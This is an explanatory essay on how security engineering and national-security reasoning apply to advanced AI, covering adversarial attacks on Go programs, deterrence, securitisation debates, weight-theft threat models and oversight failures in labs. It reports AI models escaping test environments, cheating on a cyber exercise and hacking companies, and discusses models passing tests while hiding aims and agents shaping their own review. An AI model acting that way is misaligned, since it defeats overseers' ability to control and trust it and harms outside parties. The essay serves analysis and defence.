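# Security Engineering and National-Security Reasoning in the Governance of Transformative AI

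## What security engineering and national-security reasoning are, and why they are applied to AI

Security engineering is the design of systems that must keep working when someone tries to make them fail. Banks, armies and satellite television companies all use it. National-security reasoning is how governments work out what hostile states might do, what would deter them, and how to avoid wars that neither side wants. Both have become prominent in the debate on artificial intelligence because many officials and researchers expect advanced AI to be worth stealing and perhaps fighting over.

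### The parts of a secure system

A secure system has four parts, which a bank vault can illustrate: policy, mechanisms, assurance and incentives. The policy states what must not happen, such as cash leaving the vault unless two authorised employees open the door together. Mechanisms such as the steel door, the double lock and the alarm line enforce the policy. Assurance is the evidence and argument that the vault has the protection claimed for it, and that protection often falls short. A thief with an abrasive wheel can cut into the safe at an ordinary branch in minutes, so the steel matters less than whether the alarm reaches someone who will call the police in time. Incentives are the motives of everyone involved, guards as well as thieves. Employees with keys are a large part of the problem. Banks dismiss about one in a hundred branch staff each year, mostly for petty dishonesty, which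 is a good reason to require two employees to open the door.

Any one of these can fail while the others hold. On 11 September 2001, airport screeners let the hijackers through with knives because the policy at the time allowed blades up to three inches. Incentives shaped the response to the attacks. The United States spent billions of dollars on screening passengers, which voters can see, and about $100 million on reinforcing cockpit doors, which probably did more to prevent a repeat.

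### Why a good average is not enough

Engineers knew how to protect systems from accidents long before they knew how to protect them from attackers. Anderson and Needham, in *Programming Satan's Computer*, described protecting against attackers as programming a machine whose answers are "subtly and maliciously wrong at the most inconvenient possible moment". The security writer Bruce Schneier (2001), in *Foreword to Security Engineering by Ross Anderson*, later contrasted Murphy's computer, which makes random errors, with Satan's computer, where an intelligent opponent chooses the errors and keeps attacking.

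Anderson and Needham describe a large British bank that wanted its cash machines to keep paying out at night, while its mainframes were busy. The bank wrote each customer's PIN, in encrypted form, on the card's magnetic strip. This worked every night for honest customers, but nothing on the card tied the PIN to the account. A thief with a card-encoding machine changed the account number on his own card to a stranger's, typed his own PIN, and withdrew the stranger's money. The machine accepted the PIN because it matched the one on the strip, so the thief did not need to break the encryption.

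Suppose, for illustration, that a system mishandles one input in a million. A user who makes ordinary mistakes will almost never hit a bad input. An attacker who can try a million inputs at random will hit one with probability 1 − (1 − 0.000001)^1,000,000, or about 63%, and an attacker who learns from each failure will need far fewer tries. The designer therefore needs to know how easily an opponent can find a bad input, which the average failure rate doesn't measure.

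AI systems have a severe form of this weakness, shown most clearly in the board game Go. In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (2022), researchers trained programs solely to beat KataGo, the strongest publicly available Go system. The programs won more than 97% of games against KataGo when it searched deeply enough to outplay any human, and training them took less than 14% of the computing power used to train KataGo. The same programs lost to human amateurs. They beat KataGo because it misjudges groups of stones that form a ring.

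*Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* (Tseng, McLean et al., 2024) tested three ways to defend Go AIs against adversarial attacks. Training KataGo on examples of the attack worked perfectly against the original attacker, but after retraining, that attacker won 92% of games. The retraining used 8% as much computing power as the defence. Nine alternating rounds of attack and defence produced a system that still lost 81% of games to a new opponent. Using a different type of neural network did not help either.

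The defences made attacks harder, which is most of what security engineering achieves anywhere. The attacker's win rate fell to 56% against one defended version of KataGo when it could search very deeply before each move. But Go should have been easy to defend, because it has few legal moves, the defender was superhuman, and people can teach novices to avoid the attack. Results from one game can't establish what will happen with general-purpose models, but *Position* (2025), a paper on certified defences for machine learning, describes a similar history, in which each defence addressed a known attack and attackers then looked for one that nobody had defended against.

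### How national-security planners reason

In *Cooperation Under the Security Dilemma*, the political scientist Robert Jervis (1978) argued that even states satisfied with the status quo have trouble reaching shared goals, because no authority above them can enforce their promises. This leads to the security dilemma, in which steps one state takes for its own safety make others less safe, so they respond in kind. A householder can put bars on the windows without threatening the neighbors, but before the First World War, a British navy large enough to protect British shipping could also raid German coasts and cut off German colonies. The Foreign Secretary, Sir Edward Grey, told the king that a superior German fleet would expose Britain to conquest, while no British naval victory could bring Britain nearer to Berlin. Jervis calls the British position half correct, because Germany was building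 its fleet against Britain, but Germans could also see that Britain was able to threaten their trade and colonies.

The security dilemma is more severe when a state would suffer more from wrongly trusting a rival. A state that could survive being cheated can wait for clear evidence, whereas one that expects a single betrayal to destroy it has reason to arm or strike early. Much of the argument about AI therefore depends on whether a lead could be decisive, since if it could not, everyone would have time to wait. This kind of reasoning also tends to overlook the possibility that both sides hold back. Jervis illustrates the error with a 1903 British army memorandum that compared the outcomes if Britain, Russia or both built a railway to Seistan, near the border of Persia and Afghanistan, but omitted the case in which neither did.

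Deterrence is dissuading an opponent from acting by making the expected loss exceed the expected gain. Center on Law and Security (2015) describes it as influencing an adversary's calculation of costs and benefits. The expected loss is the penalty multiplied by the chance that it is imposed, so a severe threat that nobody believes may deter less than a modest, credible one. Mutually assured destruction, the Cold War condition in which either superpower could destroy the other even after being struck first, was the extreme case of this logic.

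Planners also have to ask what happens if deterrence fails. *Dangerous Thresholds*, a 2008 study by the American research organisation RAND, defines escalation as an increase in the intensity or scope of a conflict that crosses a threshold at least one participant considers significant. The thresholds therefore depend partly on perception, and a government can cross one on purpose, by accident, or without knowing that it mattered to the other side. The US Air Force commissioned the study after a 2004 war game escalated out of control, surprising the people running it as much as the players.

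National-security reasoning depends on estimates of what a rival has and wants, usually based on patchy evidence. According to the National Intelligence University, the attacks of 2001 and the later intelligence estimate on weapons of mass destruction led Congress to demand that analysts state their uncertainty properly. The resulting directive, *ICD 203*, was issued by ODNI, the office that oversees the US intelligence agencies. It calls for analysts to explain where their uncertainty comes from and name indicators that would change it. It also distinguishes likelihood from confidence, since an analyst can think an event probable but have low confidence in that judgment because it rests on one weak source. The agencies struggled to apply the directive because it required analysts to give a level of confidence but didn't define the levels.

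AI makes such estimates even harder. An analyst can count missiles and aircraft in satellite photographs. But *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) points out that AI is hard to count and that tests of its capabilities are imprecise. Two governments could look at the same evidence and each conclude that it was ahead.

### Transformative AI and the three threats

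Transformative AI means AI that changes the economy, science and the balance of power about as much as the Industrial Revolution did, or more. Superintelligence is a stronger notion, meaning AI that is far better than humans at nearly all cognitive tasks. The companies that train the most capable models, among them OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, are called frontier labs. They most need to guard a model's weights, the numbers it learns in training. Producing the weights can occupy a very large data centre for months, but they are stored as files. Anyone who copies the files has the model, and the owner may not notice the theft because the originals are still there. RAND defines five security levels, based on how strong an attacker a lab's protections can withstand.

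*Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) sorts the dangers of AI into rival states, rogue actors and loss of control, and most of the literature uses some version of that list.

The fear about rival states is that one will gain a decisive strategic advantage, a lead large enough to impose its will on all others and keep that position. Hendrycks and colleagues imagine AI that finds submerged nuclear submarines and mobile missile launchers, or that makes missile defence reliable enough to remove an enemy's ability to strike back. The feasibility of these capabilities is disputed. Rendall and colleagues cite the political scientist James Fearon, who thinks countermeasures would defeat such schemes even if a superintelligence devised them. They add that the fear of such schemes could by itself make governments quick to use force in a crisis.

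Malicious non-state actors, such as terrorist groups, worry planners because AI could give them skills that used to require a state programme, above all in biological weapons and in cyberattacks on power grids and other infrastructure. In *Focusing AI Governance on Qualitative Capability Leaps*, published in The Regulatory Review, the legal scholar Kevin Frazier notes that a government can keep some watch on another state's purchases of chemicals and equipment, but it cannot watch everyone. Deterrence is also much less effective against people who have no territory to lose.

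Loss of control is a situation in which people can no longer direct, correct or stop an AI system. Unlike the other risks, it needs no enemy at the start. The Federation of American Scientists' *Converging Risks* (2026) shows where this makes the usual tools harder to apply. The report uses a standard national-security formula, risk = threat × vulnerability × consequence. Threat covers who might do harm and with what means, vulnerability covers the weaknesses they could exploit, and consequence covers the damage. Because the terms are multiplied, cutting any one of them close to zero greatly reduces the risk. With a powerful AI system, however, weak oversight is a vulnerability that can turn the system itself into the threat, so the first two terms are not independent. They are not independent with human attackers either, because attackers tend to go wherever the weakness is.

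The three dangers also make one another more likely. A government that fears its rival may skip safety work and lose control of what it builds, and a terrorist may end up with weights that a spy stole. Rendall and colleagues treat loss of control as the one new risk in an AI race, alongside the familiar risks of being overtaken and starting a war.

### How the two traditions came to AI

Security engineering was applied to AI before national-security reasoning was. The idea came from *Inside the Twisted Mind of the Security Professional* (Schneier, 2008), which describes the "security mindset" as the habit of looking for ways a thing can fail. Schneier's example was a toy ant farm that came with a card to post to the company, which would then mail the ants. His friend was surprised that anyone could get ants by post, but Schneier was interested that the company would send live ants to any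 address a stranger gave it. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a Californian nonprofit that was among the first to study the dangers of superintelligence, took up the idea in *AI Risk and the Security Mindset*.

Security engineering assumes an adversary, such as a bank robber, and it was unclear who the adversary would be when an AI system merely malfunctioned. The dialogue *Security Mindset and Ordinary Paranoia* argues that adversaries are dangerous because they optimise, searching systematically in a way that pushes a system into states its designer never imagined, and that such a search need not have a hostile person behind it. The Go results are consistent with this, since an automatic training process found the flaw in KataGo. They do not show that an AI system would search for flaws in its own supervision, which requires separate evidence.

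National-security reasoning entered AI governance through the analogy with nuclear weapons. RAND had been one of the main centres of deterrence research since the 1940s, as its *Deterrence -- From Cold War to Long War* (2008) recounts, so a large body of theory already existed when people began to ask what states would do about superintelligence. The philosopher Nick Bostrom's *Superintelligence* (2014) discussed how the first project to build such a system might come to dominate the world. In June 2024 Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, published *Situational Awareness*, a long essay with a chapter titled "The Free World Must Prevail". That year the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, recommended a programme modelled on the Manhattan Project to acquire artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that matches the most competent people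 at most cognitive tasks.

*Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), co-written by a former chief executive of Google, proposed that states deter one another's bids for AI dominance by threatening sabotage. Hendrycks and colleagues reject comparisons with electricity or the printing press as too mild. They compare AI to nuclear, chemical and biological technology instead, and AI chips to uranium. The chip comparison is fair because chips are physical, scarce and possible to track. Model weights fit the nuclear comparison poorly because a thief can copy them and leave the original in place, which is impossible with a warhead. Some people also dispute that AI belongs in the same category as these weapons technologies. The Federation of American Scientists describes three camps in the policy debate: one that thinks AI is oversold, one that sees it as a powerful but normal technology like steam or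 electricity, and one that expects systems able to act on their own and perhaps escape control. The nuclear comparison is a natural starting point only for the third camp.

By December 2026, governments treat AI as a security matter mainly where it involves their rivals. President Trump has said that "WHOEVER WINS AI, WINS!", and in October he announced a Super Intelligence Force whose declared task is to keep the United States ahead. The director of national intelligence heads it, and a senior Pentagon official is among its leaders. On loss of control, Washington has settled for a voluntary accord in which AI companies promise to work with independent auditors and to keep their tools from hacking into systems in unintended ways. The Hindustan Times' *After White House accord, Trump announces formation of Super Intelligence Force* reported that the president has repeatedly called warnings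 about AI a hoax, even after OpenAI and Anthropic disclosed that their own agents had broken into other companies' systems. It is less clear whether China is racing. Rendall and colleagues, writing this autumn, judge that it does not yet appear set on racing to superintelligence, and they advise the United States not to provoke it into starting.

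## Deciding whether a problem with AI is a security problem

Security methods slow work down and keep information from people who could use it, so a planner should first check that a problem calls for them. Three questions settle most cases. Is there an opponent who adapts? Can one failure be fatal? Does secrecy help more than openness?

### What the questions test

When an opponent can adapt, a system's good record is much weaker evidence that it will keep working, as the attacks on the Go program KataGo showed. A thief who gets past a bank's fraud filter will use the same trick again, whereas power cuts don't look for weaknesses in a hospital's generator.

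How much protection is worthwhile depends on whether one failure can be fatal. In a comment on *Security Mindset and the Logistic Success Curve*, a former fraud-prevention consultant doubted that large companies are wrong to tolerate some fraud, because the losses are a tiny part of their costs and would have to grow about a hundredfold to ruin them. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of MIRI, describes the opposite situation in Arbital's *AI safety mindset*. NASA's space probes don't pose a security problem in the usual sense, because no enemy is trying to crash them, but NASA takes extreme care because each probe gets only one launch. Its engineers would fix software that crashed when seven planets lined up, even if that would never happen during the mission.

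Secrecy hides weaknesses from attackers, but also from anyone who might repair them. Cryptographers publish their algorithms and hide only the keys, because anyone can design a cipher they can't break themselves, and only years of attack by other experts can show that it is any good.

### Weights, sepsis and jobs

Theft of model weights is a security problem on all three counts. A spy who finds the network well guarded will try to bribe an employee, and a lab can't recall a stolen copy. Secrecy protects the weights themselves, though a lab still gains from letting trusted outsiders attack its defences. How much the theft matters to anyone else depends on what the model can do and how soon others would have matched it.

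An accidental failure usually isn't a security problem. The American software company Epic sold hospitals a tool for predicting sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. In use, it missed two-thirds of cases, according to Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor's *AI as Normal Technology*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute. Nobody was trying to fool the tool. A missed case can kill a patient, but the hospital survives and can notice the pattern and correct it, and publishing its results warns other hospitals. The remedy is better testing and open reporting. If someone learned to trigger such a failure on purpose, it would become a security problem, so planners should reconsider the question whenever a system gets new users or new uses.

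Job losses are even further from being a security problem. Employers might dodge a tax on automation, but they aren't trying to cause unemployment. The harm builds up over months or years, which leaves time to change course, and governments need public statistics to detect it. There is also little sign of an emergency so far. *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention* (Kapoor and Narayanan, Knight First Amendment Institute, 2026) cites the journalist Derek Thompson's observation that US unemployment is below 5%, with employment and wages rising even in jobs that seemed easy to automate.

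The test is hardest to apply when the AI system itself might be the opponent.

### Does alignment need the security mindset?

For Schneier, the security mindset is mainly about noticing weaknesses, and deciding whether to fix them is separate. For example, a student who collected her car from a dealership by giving only her last name wondered who else could do the same. Whether the dealership should check more carefully depends on factors such as its liability and insurance.

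In *Security Mindset and Ordinary Paranoia*, Yudkowsky asks programmers to do more than imagine thieves. A programmer with what he calls ordinary paranoia encrypts the password file, then hides the key elsewhere. A better programmer stores only a one-way hash of each password, a scrambled version that the computer can check a password against but can't turn back into the original. A thief who reads the file still doesn't have the passwords, so the programmer no longer has to assume that nobody will read it.

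Yudkowsky applies the same rule to AI alignment, the work of making AI systems pursue the aims their developers intend. When someone told him that an AI was unlikely to gain power very fast while running overnight, he replied that nobody should have to guess. Developers should build the system to stop after a set amount of improvement and wait for a person to check it. It should also ask permission before using a new capability, because an operator with a stop button may be too slow.

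Quintin Pope (2023), in *My Objections to “We’re All Gonna Die with Eliezer Yudkowsky”*, objected that training has no opponent. Attackers will adapt to a defence that blocks 99% of new attacks until it blocks almost none. But if an alignment technique produces an AI with acceptable values 99% of the time, gradient descent, the procedure that adjusts a model's weights during training, won't adapt to defeat it. Pope also doubts that intuitions from computer security apply to machine learning at all. Researchers can swap neighbouring layers of a language model with little loss of performance, while swapping the steps of a cryptographic protocol usually breaks it. He does expect opponents after release, since some users will search for prompts that make a model misbehave, but he thinks the model takes no part in those attacks.

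His critics reply that training might produce the opponent. A model might end up with aims its developers didn't intend, and understand that they would retrain it if they found out. It would then have a reason to behave well in tests, so a high score would show only that it was good at passing them.

The two sides disagree less than they appear to. Pope accepts that a misaligned model would be an adversary and would call for security thinking, while his critics agree that gradient descent isn't trying to trick anyone. Yudkowsky writes that an AI should not be an adversary "if everything goes right", though he considers that a large "if". He also thinks nobody could reliably contain a hostile superintelligence, so the first line of defence has to be an AI that doesn't want to do harm.

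People still disagree about how often training would produce a hostile model. A commenter on Yudkowsky's article said it makes a good case for expecting a powerful system to pursue a badly chosen goal in unwelcome ways. But the commenter found no defence in the article of the stronger, more speculative claim that training may produce a system with a different goal of its own.

Events have since weakened Pope's claim that the pressure comes only from users. In *Locked Down*, the policy analyst Anton Leicht recounts that in 2026 an OpenAI model broke out of a test without being told to and attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. By his account, the model was cheating on a cybersecurity exercise. A model that breaks rules to get a better score is already a problem for whoever guards the test, but its behavior is weaker evidence that models will conceal their aims through months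 of training.

Pope's 99% may also be too low even if he is right that training has no opponent. Suppose companies train 20 very powerful models, each with an independent 1% chance of being misaligned, and one misaligned model is enough for a catastrophe. The chance of a catastrophe is then 1 − 0.99^20, or about 18%, even with no adaptive opponent. Like NASA, the planner needs a far lower failure rate because there may be no second attempt.

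### How the label changes the problem

The political scientists Barry Buzan, Ole Wæver and Jaap de Wilde argued in *Security: A New Framework for Analysis* (1998) that calling something a security issue is itself a political act. In the process they called securitisation, someone with authority presents an issue as a threat to the survival of the state, or of something else people value. If the audience agrees, measures that would normally be unacceptable start to seem justified. Road accidents kill roughly as many Americans each month as the attacks of 11 September 2001 did, but only the attacks led to wars and detention without trial. The theory holds that the size of a danger doesn't by itself determine whether people treat it as an emergency. It applies to real threats as well as imaginary ones.

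It also matters whose survival is at stake. Nathan Sears (2023) compared attempts to address dangers to all humanity, including nuclear weapons, biological weapons and the hole in the ozone layer. He found that great powers tended to fail when each put its own national survival first, as they did over international control of atomic energy in the 1940s. They did better over the ozone layer, where the idea of a common danger prevailed. But the chemicals that destroy ozone gave nobody a military advantage, which may explain the success better than how people described the problem. AI is more like atomic energy in this respect.

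Critics have used this theory against Aschenbrenner's *Situational Awareness*, the best-known argument for treating superintelligence as a matter of national security. In the chapter summaries reproduced in BMann Consulting's *Article: Situational Awareness*, he argued that superintelligence would give a decisive economic and military advantage, that China was still in the race, and that the labs were not on track to keep their secrets from state spies. He expected some form of government project by 2027 or 2028. Axios' *Leopold Aschenbrenner's "Situational Awareness"* (2024) highlighted his prediction that the United States would leak key breakthroughs to the Chinese Communist Party within 12 to 24 months, and noted that he is an AI investor. He also argued that a country one or two years ahead could spend some months making its systems safe, but a country only one or two months ahead could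 not.

The critics doubt that a government would spend its lead that way. The United States continued the Manhattan Project after learning that Germany was not close to building an atomic bomb, and in the late 1950s many Americans feared a Soviet missile lead that did not exist. Critics also complain that Aschenbrenner dismissed a pause in AI development almost without argument. And if superintelligence could overcome nuclear deterrents, as he believes, a rival would have a motive to attack before it arrived.

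Some add that technological superiority did not win the war in Afghanistan. That reply is weaker, since the United States used only a small part of its strength there, and a large enough lead in AI might make victory easy. Aschenbrenner can also answer that the critics have to show that cooperation is possible, and Sears's own cases give limited grounds for hope. His advice to protect the labs holds either way, because a joint international project would also need to guard its weights against theft.

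In *The Self-Fulfilling Prophecy of AI Securitisation* (2025), Leicht described how a forecast like Aschenbrenner's could bring about what it predicts. Leicht pointed out that when people expect the security services to take over AI, large labs can build relationships with government that newcomers can't match, defence contractors get business, and safety advocates get a hearing from Republicans who would never regulate a commercial product. Everyone else then adjusts to the expected policy, which makes it more likely. At the time, Leicht saw little sign that the US government was moving that way. Defence contracts for AI were small, and President Trump had presented Stargate, a $500 billion private investment in computing for OpenAI, mostly in civilian terms. Leicht warned that the change would be hard to reverse, partly because secrecy would shut out the experts and voters who might object.

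A year later, Leicht had largely given up on preventing securitisation. In *Locked Down* (2026), he argues that it will happen because the risks are real and states don't tolerate private actors who can threaten their monopoly on force. The US government's behaviour that year supports his argument. Lawfare reports that the administration banned worldwide access to Anthropic's Mythos model and barred the public release of OpenAI's latest model for fear of cyberattacks, then lifted both restrictions at the end of June. Banks can want protection from cyberattacks without any view on superintelligence, and Leicht says the Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, became involved because small banks were worried about their cybersecurity.

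This is good evidence that governments will react to dangerous capabilities whatever analysts call them, but it doesn't show that they must react in any particular way. Leicht now concentrates on who holds the power, and wants civilian agencies, Congress and outside evaluators to share it so that intelligence agencies don't judge AI models alone and in secret.

### Putting resilience first

Others accept that AI is dangerous but would put most of the effort elsewhere. In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (November 2026) call advanced AI transformative and expect its capabilities to keep improving quickly. They also expect highly capable models to remain widely available. Alignment is therefore only one part of the defence they propose. They consider resilience the most neglected part and say it "must become central". Resilience here means society's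 capacity to withstand and recover from harm, whoever caused it.

Kapoor and Narayanan had explained earlier in the year why they distrust attempts to keep dangerous AI from people who would misuse it. Controls on nuclear weapons work, to a degree, because a bomb needs enriched uranium, which is hard to get. The main techniques for building AI are public, and models that anyone can download are at most a few months behind the best ones. Restrictions can delay access by those months, but a government that wanted a longer delay would have to control what companies release and perhaps what researchers publish. Kapoor and Narayanan regard such measures as extraordinary to the extent that they act on harms that haven't happened, burden people who aren't responsible for those harms, and bypass normal lawmaking. A measure with any of these features needs stronger justification, but isn't ruled out.

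Kapoor and Narayanan's alternative is fairly mundane. Governments would pay for AI-assisted security testing of schools, hospitals and power grids, and reward experts who report flaws. Against biological attacks, they would screen orders for synthetic DNA and track dangerous materials, which would also hinder attackers who don't use AI. Kapoor and Narayanan point out that automated tools have for years been better than people at finding some software flaws. These tools were free to everyone and became a standard part of defence. They admit that security was worse than this suggests in the early days of the internet, when 15-year-olds could bring down major websites.

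Thompson agrees with them about jobs but not about safety, because AI models acquire dangerous abilities that even their developers didn't foresee. A society can't easily prepare for an attack that nobody has imagined. Resilience works well against a series of moderate cyberattacks, because defenders learn something from each one, but less well against dangers such as a loss of control, where society might not recover from the first failure. However, secrecy and export controls do nothing to protect a hospital once an attacker has a capable model.

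Kapoor and Narayanan argue, plausibly, that resilience is neglected because it needs legislation, money and cooperation among many agencies, while a president can restrict a handful of companies by order. A government can pursue both approaches, however. The framework Anthropic (2026) published in June combines testing and disclosure duties for developers with public investment in making biological and cyber attacks harder to carry out.

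### One model, several plans

Suppose a lab tells the government that its new model can find serious flaws in hospital software. A planner persuaded by *Situational Awareness* would worry first about China. She would keep the model secret, spend heavily on protecting its weights, and bring the lab closer to the national-security agencies. A planner who followed Leicht would let the government test the model before release, but would also give the results to a civilian agency and outside evaluators, and ask Congress to limit what officials could block. A planner who put resilience first would immediately give the model's findings to the hospitals and pay people to make the repairs. She might accept a short delay in release, but only to give the hospitals time to finish.

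A planner's position in the dispute over the security mindset would affect how they tested the model itself. A planner who agreed with Yudkowsky would assume that the model might behave differently when it recognised a test, and would require a person's approval before it tried anything new on a hospital network. A planner who agreed with Pope would spend more on the examples and rewards used in training, and would keep most of the adversarial testing for attacks by users. If the model then tried to get round its restrictions without any user prompting it, the second planner would have good reason to adopt the first planner's precautions.

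## Writing a threat model for an advanced AI project

A threat model is a written account of what must be protected, from whom, against which actions, and on which assumptions. Planners who disagree about AI can compare their threat models line by line to see whether they differ over an attacker, a route of attack, or an assumption. Suppose a lab is about to train its most capable model, and plans to keep it in-house for some months and let it write much of the lab's own code.

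### Assets, actors and assumptions

The planner first lists what the lab has to protect. The weights usually come first, because a thief needs only a copy to use the model. Algorithmic know-how, meaning the methods that make training cheaper or models better, is harder to guard because employees remember it and may take it to a competitor. The lab also has to protect training integrity, which means that nobody has tampered with the data, code or rewards that shape the model. A lab could keep its weights secret and still have a model that a saboteur had trained to misbehave whenever it saw a certain phrase. The computing hardware needs protection too, since attackers might damage it or secretly use it for their own work.

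A threat model should also include harm to the public. *Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk* (Carlucci, Fillingham and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes a developer's losses from society's. When someone steals a model, the developer loses intellectual property, but everyone else may face the uncontrolled spread of a dangerous capability. A planner who counts only the developer's losses will spend too little on preventing theft.

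Next come the people and systems that could threaten those assets, with their aims and means.

| Actor | Possible aims | Means | Example of a route |
|---|---|---|---|
| Criminals | Extortion, resale | Bought hacking tools, stolen passwords | Tricking an employee into logging in to a fake site |
| Insiders | Money, ideology, a grudge | Legitimate access, knowledge of the defences | Copying files during ordinary work |
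| Foreign states | Catching up, or slowing the lab down | Intelligence services, influence over suppliers | Tampering with hardware before delivery |
| The lab's leadership or home government | Speed, or power over rivals and citizens | Legal authority, control of the security staff | Ordering staff to remove a safeguard |
| The AI system | Finishing a task by forbidden means, or an aim of its own | The permissions it has, and its speed | Changing code that nobody checks closely |

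RAND's attacker classes, which range from amateurs to the top operations of the most capable states, help planners specify an outside attacker's strength. They help less with the last two rows, which planners are also most likely to leave out.

The lab's leadership and a government customer can both have aims that others in the lab would want to resist, though it's awkward for a planner to list an employer or a customer as threats. *AI and the Future of National Security* (Tkeshelashvili, Verma and colleagues, 2026) recounts how contract talks between Anthropic and the Pentagon broke down early in 2026 over autonomous weapons targeting and domestic mass surveillance. A planner at Anthropic would have had to consider a customer that wanted uses the company had ruled out, while a Pentagon planner would have worried about a supplier that could refuse.

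Locks and encryption do little against someone who can give orders to the guards. The usual defence is to divide authority, for example by requiring approval from two people who don't report to the same manager, and by letting an outside evaluator see the logs. Carlucci and colleagues used public frameworks and regulations to reconstruct how a typical frontier lab is run, and found a gap in this division of authority. Someone had the power to expand a model's internal use before an audit, but they found nobody named in the documents with the matching power to reduce it. Labs may have such a person without having said so publicly.

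A lab can list the AI system as a possible adversary before anyone settles whether training tends to produce hostile models. Several models broke out of their test environments in the summer of 2026, and the lab has to plan for that whatever the cause. *Horizon 2* (2025), which the Australian charity Good Ancestors submitted to its government, points out that cybersecurity frameworks assume adversaries with human abilities and motives. Fear of prison, for instance, restrains many employees, but there is no reason to expect it to restrain an AI agent.

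Good Ancestors also distinguishes an agent that does its assigned task badly from one that competently pursues a different goal. The first calls for checking the agent's work, and the second calls for limiting its access. In either case, the planner can list what the agent could do with its current permissions, which is easier to establish than its goals.

Finally, the planner writes down what has to be true for the defences to work. The invented lab might assume that its monitoring software detects every attempt to copy the weights, that reviewers have time to read the agent's code, and that chips arrive unmodified. The planner should make someone responsible for each assumption and name a sign that it has failed. For the second assumption, the sign might be reviewers approving long changes within a minute.

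### An attack tree for stolen weights

An attack tree starts from the attacker's goal and works backward to the routes that would reach it, then to the steps each route requires. The attacker needs only one route but must complete every step on it. Safety engineers use the same idea for accidents. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (Murray, Barrett and colleagues, 2025) explains that fault tree analysis starts from an unwanted outcome, such as a system failure, and works back to the combinations of causes that could produce it.

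Suppose the lab wants to know how likely it is to lose its weights in the coming year. The figures in this example are invented.

- Someone copies the weights (any one route is enough)
  - An insider takes them: 0.10
    - The insider obtains credentials: 0.4
    - The insider then escapes detection: 0.25
  - A remote intruder takes them: 0.08
  - Someone gets in through the supply chain: 0.04

The insider must complete both steps, so the planner multiplies 0.4 by 0.25 to get 0.10. For the three routes together, the planner works out the chance that all of them fail and subtracts it from one:

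1 − (1 − 0.10) × (1 − 0.08) × (1 − 0.04) ≈ 0.205

The lab has about a 20.5% chance of losing its weights within a year. If nothing changes and each year is independent, the chance over three years is about 50%.

Halving the insider risk, either by catching more thieves or by giving fewer people credentials, would lower the total annual risk to about 16%. Eliminating the supply-chain risk would lower it only to about 17%. But if halving the insider risk led thwarted attackers to try remote intrusion instead, raising that risk from 8% to 12%, the total would rise again to nearly 20%.

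The calculation also assumes that the events are independent, and they often are not. The planner may have taken the 0.25 from the lab's experience with all its staff, but the people with credentials for the weights may be administrators who can edit the logs. If such people escape detection 60% of the time, the insider route rises to 0.24 and the total to about 33%.

Routes can also share a cause. Suppose a single monitoring system watches the staff, the network and suppliers' updates, and every figure in the tree depends on it working. If it fails in one year out of ten, and the three routes have chances of 0.4, 0.3 and 0.15 in such a year, the lab faces a 64% risk in a bad year and about 25% on average. Repairing the monitoring system would reduce the risk on all three routes, a benefit the original tree doesn't show.

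Dependence between attack routes can lower the chance of a theft in a given year. If each route keeps the same overall chance of success but the routes tend to succeed in the same years, more years pass without any theft. Dependence is most harmful between layers of defence that an attacker has to get through one after another. Three checks that each miss one attack in ten would together miss one in a thousand if they failed independently. If a shared fault also disables all three on one occasion in fifty, about 21 attacks in a thousand get through.

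One remedy is to use a Bayesian network, a diagram that gives the shared cause its own place and makes the other probabilities depend on it. *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management* (2025) also lists copulas, mathematical functions that describe how risks vary together, though choosing the right one can be difficult. A planner without the data for either method can still go through the tree and ask what single failure would weaken several defences.

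### Harm when every part works

Attack trees are good for finding ways to defeat a defence, but less good for finding harm that occurs while every part of the system works as intended. Systems-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA) was designed to find this kind of harm.

*Systematic Hazard Analysis for Frontier AI using STPA* (2025) describes four stages of analysis. First, the analyst lists the losses to avoid and the hazards that could lead to them. Second, the analyst draws the control structure, which shows who directs whom and what information comes back. Third, the analyst asks how each command in that structure could be unsafe, whether because it is missing, unnecessary, badly timed, or in force for too long or too short a time. Fourth, the analyst asks how each of these problems could arise. According to *STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control* (2025),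 problems with timing and duration may be especially hard to prevent with AI, because it can act much faster than the people in charge of it.

Carlucci and colleagues applied STPA to an AI coding agent inside a typical frontier lab, where engineers give the agent its tasks and an oversight team can shut it down. One unsafe command they identified is a shutdown issued after the agent has already done harm. This could happen because the warning waited in a queue, or because the team saw the danger at once but approval took too long. The public material they drew on includes a 30-minute monitoring delay, which is a long time for a fast agent.

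In that case the monitor raised the alarm, the team understood it, and the shutdown command worked, but the team was waiting for approval to use it. An attack tree built around whether each defence would fail could miss this problem. The lab could address it by letting whoever is on duty stop the agent and explain afterwards, whereas better detection wouldn't help.

Carlucci and colleagues used a related technique, the Functional Resonance Analysis Method (FRAM), to study how good controls decay in ordinary use. In their model, the same policies govern the engineers, the agent's restrictions, code review and monitoring. Over several months, the people who set those policies grant exceptions to get work done, delete alarm rules that have never caught anything, and leave the review rules unchanged as the amount of code grows. Each decision is reasonable, but together they weaken all four controls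 at once. A shared cause like this makes layers of defence much weaker than their separate failure rates suggest.

They also describe how review can lose its independence. The agent submits an explanation with its code. A reviewer who reads the explanation first tends to check whether the code matches it, and may not ask what else the code does. Over time, the agent's own tests and documentation also become part of the standard people use to judge its later work.

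These are hypotheses about how a lab could fail. FRAM is meant for people who can watch the work being done, but Carlucci and colleagues worked from public documents. They also accept that other analysts might draw a different control structure. FRAM assumes that people and machines are doing their best in imperfect conditions, so if the AI were adapting its behaviour to avoid the monitors, the planner would have to return to the attack tree and treat the AI as the attacker.

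### Finding the permissions that matter

Many remedies for these hazards limit what the AI system may do, so a lab or agency needs to know which limits are worth imposing. Pistillo, Faraone and Herman (2026), in *Backchaining Loss of Control Mitigations from Mission-Specific Benchmarks in National Security*, suggest starting with the system's mistakes. The lab or agency would test the system on questions that resemble its real job, collect the wrong answers, and work out which permissions the system would need to act on each of them. It would then remove the permissions needed to act on a wrong answer but not on the right one.

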